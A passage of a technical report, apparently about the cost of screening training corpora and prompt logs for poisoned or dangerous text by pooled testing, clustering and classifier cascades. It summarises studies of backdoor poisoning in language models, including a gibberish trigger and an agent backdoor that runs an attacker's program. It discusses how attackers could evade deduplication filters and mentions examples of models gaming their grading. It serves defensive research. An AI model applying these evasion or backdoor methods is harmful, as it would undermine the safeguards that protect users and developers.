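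This experiment needs separate clusters of harmless documents to check whether repetition triggers false positives. Some of those clusters should contain one poisoned copy. This may be the hardest case for a pooled test, since the poisoned document's neighbours look almost identical to it. *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026) found that models already struggled to pick out relevant evidence among 128 sentences when the distractors closely resembled it. In *LongGuard*, by contrast, filler on the same subject as the dangerous text raised average recall by about 2 to 4 points compared with random filler. Text on a dangerous subject may make a guard model more sensitive, while near-copies may hide a small change, but neither study tested a poisoned copy among clean ones.

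An operator could later estimate dilution from its own screening records. *Bayesian group testing regression with a shape-free dilution curve* (2026) provides a method for pools of mixed sizes tested by Dorfman's procedure. The method assumes that items are positive independently of each other, given their recorded characteristics, so it would need adapting to clusters.

The experiment should also include a third arrangement that pools one representative from each cluster. Clustered pooling would justify its extra tests and tokens only if it found enough poisoned variants that pooling only the representatives would miss.

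## Measurements of how rare and how clustered dangerous items are

To predict how many tests pooling would save on a real corpus, a screener needs to know how many items are dangerous and how many clusters they form. Published poisoning attacks have worked when only about one document in a million was poisoned, and the poisoned documents were mostly not near-duplicates. Text that is harmful in a broad sense is much more common, at a few percent of web pages. The share of documents that are duplicates ranges from almost zero to about three quarters, depending on the text collection, but the available figures cover all documents, not just the dangerous ones.

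### Poisoning with 250 documents

The main evidence on how little poison an attacker needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the word "SUDO" in angle brackets.

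The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned models that had already been trained, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

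If an ordinary document has 1,000 tokens, the largest training set held about 260 million documents, and about one in a million was poisoned. In the standard training set for the smallest models, about one in 48,000 was poisoned. By Dorfman's formula, pooling at the best pool size would take about 110,000 tests on the smaller set and 510,000 on the larger one. The larger set has about 22 times as many documents but would take less than five times as many tests, because the number of tests grows only with the square root of the corpus size when the number of poisoned documents is fixed.

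UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes that poisoning may be easier than previously believed. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing code with hidden flaws. The study also did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

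### Whether deduplication would group the poison

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random from the model's vocabulary. The openings and random tokens differed from document to document, so the trigger was the only text they all shared.

MinHash would almost certainly treat these poisoned documents as unrelated, although Souly and colleagues did not test this. The trigger is a single word, so any five-word shingle containing it also contains neighbouring words, which differ between documents. Two poisoned documents therefore have a similarity close to zero. Embeddings might group them, since strings of random tokens probably get similar vectors, but a simple gibberish filter would then catch them too, making pooling unnecessary.

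### An example with a billion documents

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a prevalence of one in four million. The numbers below are derived from Dorfman's formula, assuming that tests never err.

If 250 poisoned documents are scattered among a billion, the best pool size is √(1,000,000,000/250), or 2,000. The screener runs 500,000 pooled tests. At most 250 pools test positive, so the screener retests at most 500,000 documents. The total is about a million tests, or 0.1% of the number needed to test every document individually.

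If the 250 documents sit in one contiguous cluster, a single pool can hold them all. With pools of k, the screener then runs 1,000,000,000/k pooled tests and k retests. The total is lowest, at about 63,000 tests, when k is about 31,600, the square root of a billion. Clustering cuts the number of tests by a factor of about 16, the square root of 250.

| Pool size | Tests if scattered | Tests if in one cluster |
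|---|---|---|
| Best for each case | 1.0 million (pools of 2,000) | 63,000 (pools of 31,600) |
| 2,000 | 1.0 million | 502,000 |
| 100 | 10.025 million | 10.000 million |
| 16 | 62.504 million | 62.500 million |

The large saving in the first row depends on pools too long for any current language model to read reliably. If each document has 1,000 tokens, a pool of 2,000 documents is two million tokens long and a pool of 31,600 is about 32 million. With pools capped at 16 documents, the first round alone takes 62.5 million tests. Scattered documents then require 4,000 retests and clustered ones about 260, so clustering saves fewer than 4,000 tests, or about 0.006% of the total.

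False alarms would also remove most of the gain. If the test flags 0.1% of clean pools, whatever their size, the screener has to retest about a million harmless documents whether the poison is scattered or clustered. The total becomes about 2.0 million tests if it is scattered and 1.1 million if it is clustered, so clustering reduces the number of tests by a factor of less than two instead of 16.

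An attacker could also split the 250 poisoned documents into smaller clusters, such as 25 on each of ten websites. If the screener kept each site's pages together, the best pool size would be 10,000 documents, and screening would take about 200,000 tests.

### Finding one document and searching for the rest

A screener may need to find only one of the 250 documents by testing. The documents share a trigger, so once the screener recognises it in one of them, an ordinary text search can find the others.

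Testing a random 1.2% of the corpus, about 12 million documents, gives a 95% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. In pools of 16, this takes about 750,000 tests, compared with 62.5 million for the whole corpus. If the test misses half of the poisoned documents, the sample must be about twice as large to keep the same chance of finding one.

Testing a sample of whole pools and then searching the rest of the corpus for the trigger is much less likely to work when poisoned documents are clustered. If all 250 poisoned documents are in one pool, a sample of 1.2% of the pools has only a 1.2% chance of including that pool. A screener who uses this method should therefore assign documents to pools at random. The method fails if the attacker uses many different triggers, or if nobody can tell which words in a document are the trigger.

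### Attacks that needed more poison

Later work suggests that a more harmful backdoor may require many more poisoned documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. The researchers poisoned only the first stage of training.

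The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned. When the trigger was file paths containing a company's name, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so on 10.5%. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the rate fell to 1.4%. A run with 20 times as many poisoned documents gave 0.8%, so the results at these low doses are too noisy to show where the attack stops working.

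These numbers are not directly comparable with the 250 documents that produced gibberish, because Souly and colleagues measured their main result before any assistant training and the behaviours were very different. But if the more reliable version of the agent attack takes hundreds of thousands of documents, it is much easier to discover. The 0.1% dose corresponds to about 500,000 documents, since 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the tokens. In a corpus of a billion documents, a random sample of 6,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. Finding all of them by Dorfman's procedure would take about 45 million tests, but the poisoned documents share the web address of the attacker's program, so after one was found, a text search could find the rest.

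The percentage of poisoned examples may also matter, not just the number of documents. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a subtler attack on fine-tuning depended on this percentage, and no defence that filtered or rewrote the data consistently stopped it.

### Poison that does not show the target behaviour

Indirect poisoning teaches a model something that appears in no training document, whereas the gibberish attack puts the unwanted behaviour directly into the training text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) used indirect poisoning to make models give a secret response to a secret prompt, so that a dataset's owner could later prove that someone had trained on the dataset.

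Researchers used a model similar to the one they wanted to influence to calculate how its parameters would change if it trained on a secret prompt and response. They searched for other texts that would change the parameters in nearly the same way. For each secret, they made 64 such texts, each 256 tokens long, and inserted them repeatedly at random points in the training data. The poisoned texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and models with up to 1.4 billion parameters learned the secrets.

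The amount of poison again mattered more than its share of the data. The effect largely persisted when the researchers doubled and quadrupled the training data without adding poison, and they estimate that a single secret required about 120,000 poisoned tokens. The 64 texts contain about 16,400 tokens, so each must have appeared about seven times. If the copies entered the corpus as separate documents, exact hashing would remove most of them and leave far fewer poisoned tokens than the estimated minimum. An attacker could avoid this by making several hundred different texts, though this would take more computation.

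A screen for the secret itself would find nothing. But the poisoned texts were barely readable, and a standard quality classifier rated them all low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise the texts, so this result is weak evidence of how easily a filter would catch a more careful attack.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report a more troubling case for pooling in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists written without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. A more worrying version used examples of a model gaming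 the way its work was graded. Adding clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers from 7% to 16%, but only when a particular instruction was present.

A test can't sensibly label a single number list dangerous, because the list's effect depends on the rest of the training set. Clustering could also make a pooled test fail, if the test trains a small model on each pool. When Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples, the share of answers in German peaked at 59% with about a third of the data poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was poisoned. A screener who grouped the poisoned examples into their own pools would therefore miss them, because the models trained on those pools would give no German answers.

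### Why an attacker would avoid clusters

Deduplication gives attackers a strong reason not to repeat themselves. If an attacker publishes 250 identical documents and the developer keeps one copy of each text, the model trains on only one poisoned document, and even 100 were too few for the gibberish attack. Enough poisoned documents to be useful to an attacker will usually survive only if the software did not recognise them as a cluster. In a corpus like FineWeb, however, identical copies can survive in different snapshots of the web, because the developers removed duplicates only within each snapshot.

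Attackers also have reasons besides avoiding detection to vary their text. Hu and colleagues wanted the backdoor to work in many situations, so they had a language model write poisoned documents on 10,000 topics, in up to 50 styles such as forum answers and manual pages. Each document repeated the same association between the trigger and the command in a different context. Word-overlap matching would probably not group these documents, but a text search for the web address they share would still find them.

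Even identical poison can escape a filter that compares whole documents if the attacker places it on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who posts comments automatically across the web. They simulated this by replacing existing comments in crawled pages, then followed the pages through the software developers use to prepare training data. Adding a filter for duplicate documents did not change how many poisoned pages survived.

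Their comments averaged about 38 words. If an attacker adds the same comment to two unrelated pages of 1,000 words each, the pages share about 34 five-word shingles out of roughly 2,030 different ones, a similarity of under 2%. Software that compares whole documents would miss the comment, though software that looks for repeated passages might catch it. A screener who sorted pages by overall similarity would therefore scatter these comments over many pools.

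Getting the poison into the corpus is the harder part. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of pages. Plain-text extraction preserved 72% of the injected comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus must try about 190,000. The researchers estimate a range of 100,000 to a million and consider it feasible with automated posting. But the poison had a limited effect on the finished models. In the largest model they trained, with 1.3 billion parameters, a 0.1% dose shifted preferences between two companies by 19 percentage points before instruction training and by less than 3 afterwards.

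Paraphrasing would add little to an attacker's costs. Writing 190,000 different comments of about 50 tokens each would take 9.5 million tokens, which would cost about $95 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Varying 250 full documents would cost a few dollars. Some kinds of poison can also survive rewording. When Graf and colleagues had software rewrite poisoned text, about two thirds of the false claims survived, but the rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions.

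Rewording might weaken each copy a little. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites an estimate that inexact copies contribute to memorisation at 0.8 times the rate of exact ones. If backdoors worked the same way, an attacker would need about 310 reworded documents to match 250 identical ones. The attacker could then escape deduplication with only about 60 more documents, and the attack by Hu and colleagues suggests that varied text may even work better.

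Some attackers will still produce clusters. A careless one might post the same text everywhere, and other sites might unknowingly copy a poisoned page. Someone who controls only one website might put all the poison there, so the screener could group the pages by address even if each is worded differently. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The poison would then be a single item, and clustering would make no difference.

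### Hazardous text in training data

Text that is dangerous to readers is harder to count than planted poison because the count depends on how "dangerous" is defined, and the available measurements use broad definitions.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a project to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from training data. Its first filter flagged documents with at least two terms from a long list, which included ordinary scientific words such as "pathogen". This flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. In a smaller set of higher-quality text for the final phase of training, the list flagged 9.4% and a trained classifier confirmed 5.0%. These figures are upper bounds on the share of dangerous text, and probably very loose ones, because the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little and targeted general knowledge related to biological threats rather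 than working instructions for a weapon.

At a prevalence of 5%, Dorfman's procedure would use pools of five and need 43% as many tests as individual testing. It would not have saved tests on the documents that the word list had already flagged, because the classifier confirmed more than half of them, and pooling saves no tests when prevalence is above 31%.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to label three million web pages for several kinds of harm. The table shows the shares it found in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and in two training sets built from that archive. "Harmful" pages promote or contain the harm, while "topical" pages only discuss the subject, as news reports do.

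| Collection | Harmful, all kinds | Harmful, illegal activities | Topical, all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

Sexual content accounts for over half of the harmful pages in Common Crawl. The category closest to hazardous instructions is illegal activities, mostly smuggling and hacking, at just under 1%. At a prevalence of 0.8%, pools of 12 would take about 18% as many tests as individual testing. Detailed instructions for mass-casualty weapons must be far rarer, but these figures don't show how much rarer.

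The topical pages are the kind of text that causes false alarms, and in FineWeb they outnumber the harmful pages by nearly three to one. A random pool of 11 FineWeb pages has a 71% chance of containing at least one topical page, so a pooled test that could not tell a report about smuggling from advice on how to smuggle would flag most pools.

### Prompt logs and online platforms

Companies rarely publish how much of their traffic breaks their rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that has measured this daily at the image-sharing site Pinterest for over a year, but they keep the results confidential. Their method is still useful to a screener choosing a pool size.

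The system samples content that a risk model scores as suspicious more often than other content, and a language model labels the sample. To remove the bias, the system weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a hundred times the usual chance counts a hundredth as much. The oversampling finds more violations for the same number of labels, and the weighting keeps the estimate representative of everything on the site.

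Dobi and colleagues warn that false alarms can dominate such an estimate. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the apparent violations are false. They correct for this with a standard formula:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If the labeller flags 0.2% of a random sample, has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and finds 90% of real violations, the true prevalence is about 0.11%. A screener who skipped this correction would use pools of about 22 items instead of the better size of about 30, but would waste few tests. For much rarer items the correction is unreliable in practice, because a tiny error in the estimated false-alarm rate can exceed the prevalence.

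Their measure also weights each item by how many people saw it, so a harmful picture with a million views counts a million times. That is sensible for judging harm on a public platform, but Dorfman's formula uses the share of items that are harmful, where the same picture counts once.

The published figures on repetition in chat logs cover prompts of all kinds. The 13,197 real prompts mentioned earlier, of which MinHash flagged 31%, came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. That count required a similarity of at least 0.9 between sets of three-word shingles, so it would have missed looser rewordings.

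Dangerous prompts could be more repetitive than ordinary ones because people share jailbreak templates, passages of text that get a model to ignore its rules. But prompts with the same template can make very different requests. If two users paste the same 400-word template and each adds a different 20-word request, their prompts share 396 of 436 five-word shingles, a similarity of 0.91. Most software would put them in the same cluster, even if one user wanted a rude poem and the other a recipe for nerve gas.

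Whether this cluster helps depends on what counts as a positive. If any attempt to jailbreak the model counts, both prompts are positive, and clustered pooling or testing a single representative would work well. If only the dangerous request counts, the cluster mixes positives with similar but harmless prompts. Pooling its members together would still save retests, but testing one representative could miss the request for nerve gas if the representative were the request for a poem.

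### How much text is duplicated

The clearest recent figures for the open web come from *Olmo 3*. Exact matching removed 66% of its documents and MinHash then removed 24% of the rest, for a total reduction of about 74%, leaving 9.8 billion documents. *FLUX* (2026) reports that 34% by size of the text in two Common Crawl snapshots was near-duplicate.

Smaller collections vary much more. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) found that 22.4% of an Armenian web corpus was near-duplicate but only 0.9% of a Russian one, using the same crawler and settings. It attributes the Armenian figure to how Armenian news sites publish. In *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), about 11% of documents were redundant copies. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, only 418 of 298,102 old Polish documents (0.14%) were removed. For older corpora, *Byte-Exact Deduplication* quotes rates from about 7% for C4 to 22% for ROOTS, a multilingual collection, but these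 come from earlier papers that may have counted duplicates differently.

These rates can be used to roughly predict how many tests clustering would save. If software removes a share d of the documents and keeps one from each cluster, the average cluster has 1/(1 − d) members. If dangerous documents also have as many copies on average as other documents, and the test works at any pool size, then by the earlier rule clustered pooling takes √(1 − d) times as many tests as random pooling. The last two columns come from these calculations.

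| Collection | Share removed | Average cluster size | Tests saved by clustered pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl, *Olmo 3* | 74% | 3.9 | 49% |
| Two web snapshots, *FLUX* | 34% (by size) | 1.5 | 19% |
| Chatbot prompts, *Byte-Exact Deduplication* | 31% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Armenian web, *From Zero to Hero* | 22% | 1.3 | 12% |
| Somali web, *SomaliWeb v1* | 11% | 1.1 | 5% |
| Russian web, *From Zero to Hero* | 0.9% | 1.01 | 0.5% |
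| Old Polish texts, *Wieszcz-XIX* | 0.1% | 1.001 | 0.1% |

Clustered pooling would save many tests only on the raw web crawl, where most duplicates are exact copies that hashing can remove with very little computation. After exact deduplication, the average cluster in the *Olmo 3* corpus has only 1.3 members, and clustered pooling would save about 13% of tests.

The Somali corpus shows why a moderate number of duplicates helps so little. In that corpus, 82% of documents have no copies, and the rest form 82,679 clusters averaging 2.4 documents each. If dangerous documents followed the same pattern, about 820 of every 1,000 would have no copies and the other 180 would form about 77 clusters. Clustered pooling would reduce the number of positive pools only from about 1,000 to about 900.

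The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that dangerous documents have an average number of copies. Spam and popular jailbreaks may have many more, and carefully planted poison may have none. A screener can check the assumption by grouping a few hundred confirmed positives with the same matching software and dividing the number of positives by the number of groups. If 300 positives form 250 groups, m is 1.2 and clustered pooling would save about 9% of tests. The positives need to come from a random sample or a full screen, because searching for copies of known examples would make the clusters look larger than they are.

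## How large screens are run today: a cheap test on every item

Developers who have published details of large text screens mostly use a cascade or a single low-compute classifier rather than pooling. A cascade works without clusters or long prompts, and the compute it uses hardly depends on how rare the positives are.

### What a cascade costs

Let c be the price of the cheap test as a fraction of the expensive one, and f the share of items that the cheap test passes on. Every item takes the cheap test and a share f also takes the expensive one, so

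relative cost = c + f

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in the Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They measure f only on harmless items because they assume harmful ones are a negligible share of traffic. If c is 2% and f is 1%, the relative cost is 3%. Screening the billion-item log would then cost $300,000, compared with $10 million for individual testing and $20,000 for ideal pools of 1,000.

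Dorfman's procedure takes about 2√p tests per item at prevalence p, so it is cheaper than the cascade when

p < ((c + f)/2)²

At a relative cost of 3%, the two methods break even at a prevalence of 0.0225%, or about one in 4,400. Pooling costs 6.3% at a prevalence of 0.1%, where the cascade is cheaper, but only 0.2% at one in a million, where pooling is cheaper.

This derivation overstates the savings from pooling because it assumes that a pooled test costs no more than an individual one and never flags a clean pool. If the pooled test flags more than 3% of clean pools, the retests alone cost more than the cascade, however rare the positives are. If a language model has to read 1,000-token documents in full, pooling can save at most about a third of the cost, so the cascade is far cheaper at every prevalence. Pooling would be cheaper only if positives were very rare, false alarms were uncommon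 and the items in a pool could share most of the computation, as short prompts do when they share a long set of instructions that the server cannot cache.

### Filtering training data

*Deep Ignorance* describes its cascade for finding text related to biological weapons in unusual detail. The first stage checks documents against a list of 6,178 terms. It needs no GPU and sent about 35 million of the 410 million pretraining documents (8.4%) to the second stage. The second stage uses ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. They split long documents into chunks and flagged a document if the classifier flagged any chunk, so harmless text could not dilute a short dangerous passage.

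The full pipeline used 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. Running the classifier accounted for about 30% of that, and almost all the rest went into producing labelled examples with larger models. Screening for a new kind of danger would require new labelled examples, whereas a pooled test that uses a prompted model would need only new instructions.

The figure of 0.83% may also understate how much computing the screen took. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the about 15,600 GPU-hours used to train one model. The gap between the two percentages could arise because the researchers did not count work on ordinary processors and because a small classifier may use large GPUs inefficiently.

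In tests, the word list found 98% of the target documents, and 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were targets. The 98% is weak evidence about web pages because many of the target documents were scientific papers from the collection that had supplied the terms, or rewritten versions of those papers. The researchers also added web pages to one test set, but only pages the word list had already flagged, so these could not show whether it missed any targets. *DETER* (2026), which describes a filter for medical text, acknowledges a similar problem. The classifier that selects the filter's training data also defines some of its evaluation data, so both may have the same blind spots.

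A word list without a second stage discards a lot of harmless text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed discussion of AI using keywords and simple rules, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The paper describes this approach as unsuitable for production and suggests adding more stages.

But a second stage does not always help. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written policy, had the best F1 score, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94, so they ran it on every document.

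The researchers also tried adding the prompted model as a second step, but this slightly raised the trained models' scores on questions about weapons, which they had aimed to lower. The small classifier alone reduced accuracy on these questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers suspect that real pretraining documents differed from the synthetic ones they had used to compare the classifiers. A screener should therefore measure the second stage's accuracy on documents the first stage passes on, rather than on a convenient test set.

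The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives an example of what a small first-stage classifier can miss. Yandex trained classifiers with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters to find web pages rich in facts, so the positives were useful rather than dangerous. The two classifiers had similar overall scores but ranked documents differently, and the smaller one rejected pages that proved valuable in training.

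Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The developers instead set the earlier stages to let more documents through and ran the larger classifier on about 5% of the corpus. This kept about 95% of the relevant documents and cut compute more than tenfold. Since c + f is below 10% and f is 5%, the earlier stages must use less than 5% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything.

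Another design uses the expensive model only to label a sample. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They labelled tokens in a sample of documents using the internal features of a 9-billion-parameter model, then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on the labels. The small classifier screened the whole corpus, so the relative cost is close to c alone. Its F1 score was 0.89 for tokens, and a version that classified whole documents scored 0.94.

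Removing tokens worked much better than removing documents, despite the lower F1 score. The largest model trained without the flagged tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents instead gave a figure of about a thirtieth. A document-level filter can miss short medical passages in documents that are mostly about something else, so dilution can occur even within a single item.

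### Reading the model's own activations

Screens of live traffic can use a first stage that needs even less compute. As a language model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The model already computes them to answer the user, so the probe adds very little work.

In the 2025 Anthropic study, a probe detected requests for help with biological weapons about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. The researchers assumed, for illustration, that the probe used 0.1% as much compute as running that model. Using the probe to screen prompts for the largest classifier cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. At some settings, the combination did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. The researchers think this is because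 the two made different mistakes, so the probe cleared many harmless prompts that the largest classifier would have flagged.

We can check the cost formula against Anthropic's later systems. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a cascade whose first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of exchanges. By the formula, the cascade uses 33% + 10% = 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on every exchange. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report. They then replaced the first classifier with a probe, which passed on 5.5% of traffic. If the probe uses no extra compute, the total falls to 5.5%, about an eighth of 43%, which matches the eightfold reduction they report.

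In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe sent it. *Exstill* (2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that this kind of screening adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

Probes work less well on long inputs, much as pooled tests work less well on large pools. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on long prompts would have cost 22 times as much, so they trained most of the probes on short ones. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, mostly computer code, that contained a harmful request. A probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 99% of these requests, and one that used a learned weighted average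 missed 88%.

The selected probe averages its scores over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of the requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% when prompted to read the whole input. Keeping the highest score gives a long harmless prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. The selected probe flagged about 1% of harmless long prompts, but one design that kept the highest single-token scores flagged 82%.

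Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini classifies the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Another setting did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

A probe can also find more harmful text than a large language model that reads the text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from sessions with AI agents. They set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe found 93.1% of harmful passages, while the large language model Kimi K3 found 72.7%.

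Part of that gap may come from the labels. Both the training and test labels came from a slower procedure in which a language model answered many questions about each passage. The probe was trained on those labels, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one call per passage. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

Alfano and colleagues also measured how much a probe reduces a system's output. When the probe shared a GPU with the model it monitored, the system produced 4.8% less output with 64 simultaneous users. Giving the probe its own GPU cut the loss to 0.6% but raised the number of GPUs from four to five.

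Probes take almost no extra computation, but only where the monitored model already processes the text. A new model has not processed its training corpus before training starts. By the accounting in *Deep Ignorance*, a single pass over the corpus with the finished model would take 24% as much computation as training it, far more than a small classifier would. Screening an old prompt log also requires a new pass unless the operator stored the activations. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), a probe is tied to one version of a model, so an operator may have to retrain it after an update.

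The table compares the cascades for which the share of items passed on is known. The relative costs come from the formula, except for the Yandex figure, and exclude training the classifiers.

| Cascade | First stage | Share passed on | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Word list | 8.4% | about 8% |
| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | Smaller classifiers | 5% | under 10% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, earlier version | Classifier at a third of the cost | 10% | 43% |
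| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, final version | Probe | 5.5% | about 5.5% |

These cascades pass on 5% to 10% of items, not the 1% in the first example. For a cascade with a relative compute of 5.5%, ideal pooling would use the compute-intensive test less whenever prevalence was below about one in 1,300. But each cascade's second stage is a trained classifier that needs little or no instruction text, so pooling would save almost no compute.

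### What each method misses

A cascade finds a positive only if both tests flag it, so it misses subtle positives that the first test clears before the second can check them. For example, in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched logs of AI agents attempting security exercises for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", to find cases where an agent had refused to continue. The search found a few, but reading the logs by hand revealed refusals that used different words, so they switched to a language model that read whole transcripts.

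A pooled test with the same language model could recognise an unusually worded refusal, but might overlook it among many other transcripts. Both methods can be adjusted to miss fewer items, but this raises their relative cost. In the billion-item log, loosening the cheap test so that it forwards 10% of items instead of 1% raises the relative cost from 3% to 12%. Cutting the pools from 1,000 items to 100 raises the relative cost of ideal pooling from 0.2% to 1%.

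Having several copies of a dangerous text does little to help a low-compute classifier catch it. If the classifier misses one copy, it will usually miss the others too, because small edits rarely change its score much. Clustered pooling, by contrast, makes copies easier to detect.

### Combining pools and cascades

A screener could use the cheap test first and then pool the items it passes on. If the cheap test misses nothing, the prevalence among those items is p/f. Pooling them takes about 2√(p/f) tests for each one, and they are a share f of the total, so

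relative cost = c + 2√(pf)

For the log, with c at 2% and f at 1%, this lowers the relative compute from 3% to 2.02%. With a probe that takes almost no compute, it falls from about 1% to 0.02%. But the items passed on are the ones that look dangerous, so a pool of 100 of them could easily cause a false alarm. If the pooled test flagged half of the clean pools, the total with c at 2% would be about 2.5%, and half of the saving would be lost.

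Pooling may be more useful for checking the items that the cascade has cleared. Dubois and colleagues advise reviewing a sample of items that a scanner did not flag, to find what it missed. When positives are rare, the sample must be very large. If the cascade missed 300 of the thousand positives in the log, about one in every 3.3 million cleared items would be a missed positive, and a sample of ten million would contain about three. Checking that sample in pools of 100 would take about 100,000 tests instead of ten million, if the test worked on pools of that size and rarely flagged clean pools.

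He, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CascadeFilter*, describe a system that combines batches with a cascade to find documents matching a description. A small model reads short extracts from several documents in one prompt and gives a separate answer for each. It then reads the full text of any document it was unsure about, and a large model decides the cases that remain. If the first two stages cost c₁ and c₂ relative to the large model, and pass on shares f₁ and f₂ of the documents they receive, then

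relative cost = c₁ + f₁c₂ + f₁f₂

The system also compares similar documents, raising its confidence in an answer when they have the same answer and lowering it when they differ. If the small model flagged one poisoned copy of a harmless page, the disagreement with its neighbours could send it to the next stage. But if the small model missed the poison, the matching answers for its clean neighbours would raise the system's confidence in the mistake.

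He and colleagues guarantee, with high probability, that the cascade's answers agree with the large model's on a chosen share of documents. This guarantee, like accuracy in the batch-prompting studies, gives little protection when positives are rare, so a screen for dangerous text needs a limit on the share of positives it misses.

### From one confirmed positive to its copies

Clusters help a cascade most directly when the screener removes copies before the first stage, which reduces the number of tests at every stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the developers removed near-duplicates, sexual content and personal data from the training corpus, but it does not give the amount removed.

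If the copies stay in the collection, a screener can search for them each time the expensive test confirms a positive. This adds little after a full screen if the cheap test treats all copies alike, because it will have flagged either the whole cluster or none of it. The search helps much more when the screener can test only part of the collection. Suppose the positives form clusters of ten and the cascade tests a random tenth of the items without error. The sample has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one member of a given cluster, so searching for copies raises the share of positives found from 10% to 65%. Screening the sample costs 0.3% as much as individually testing the whole collection.

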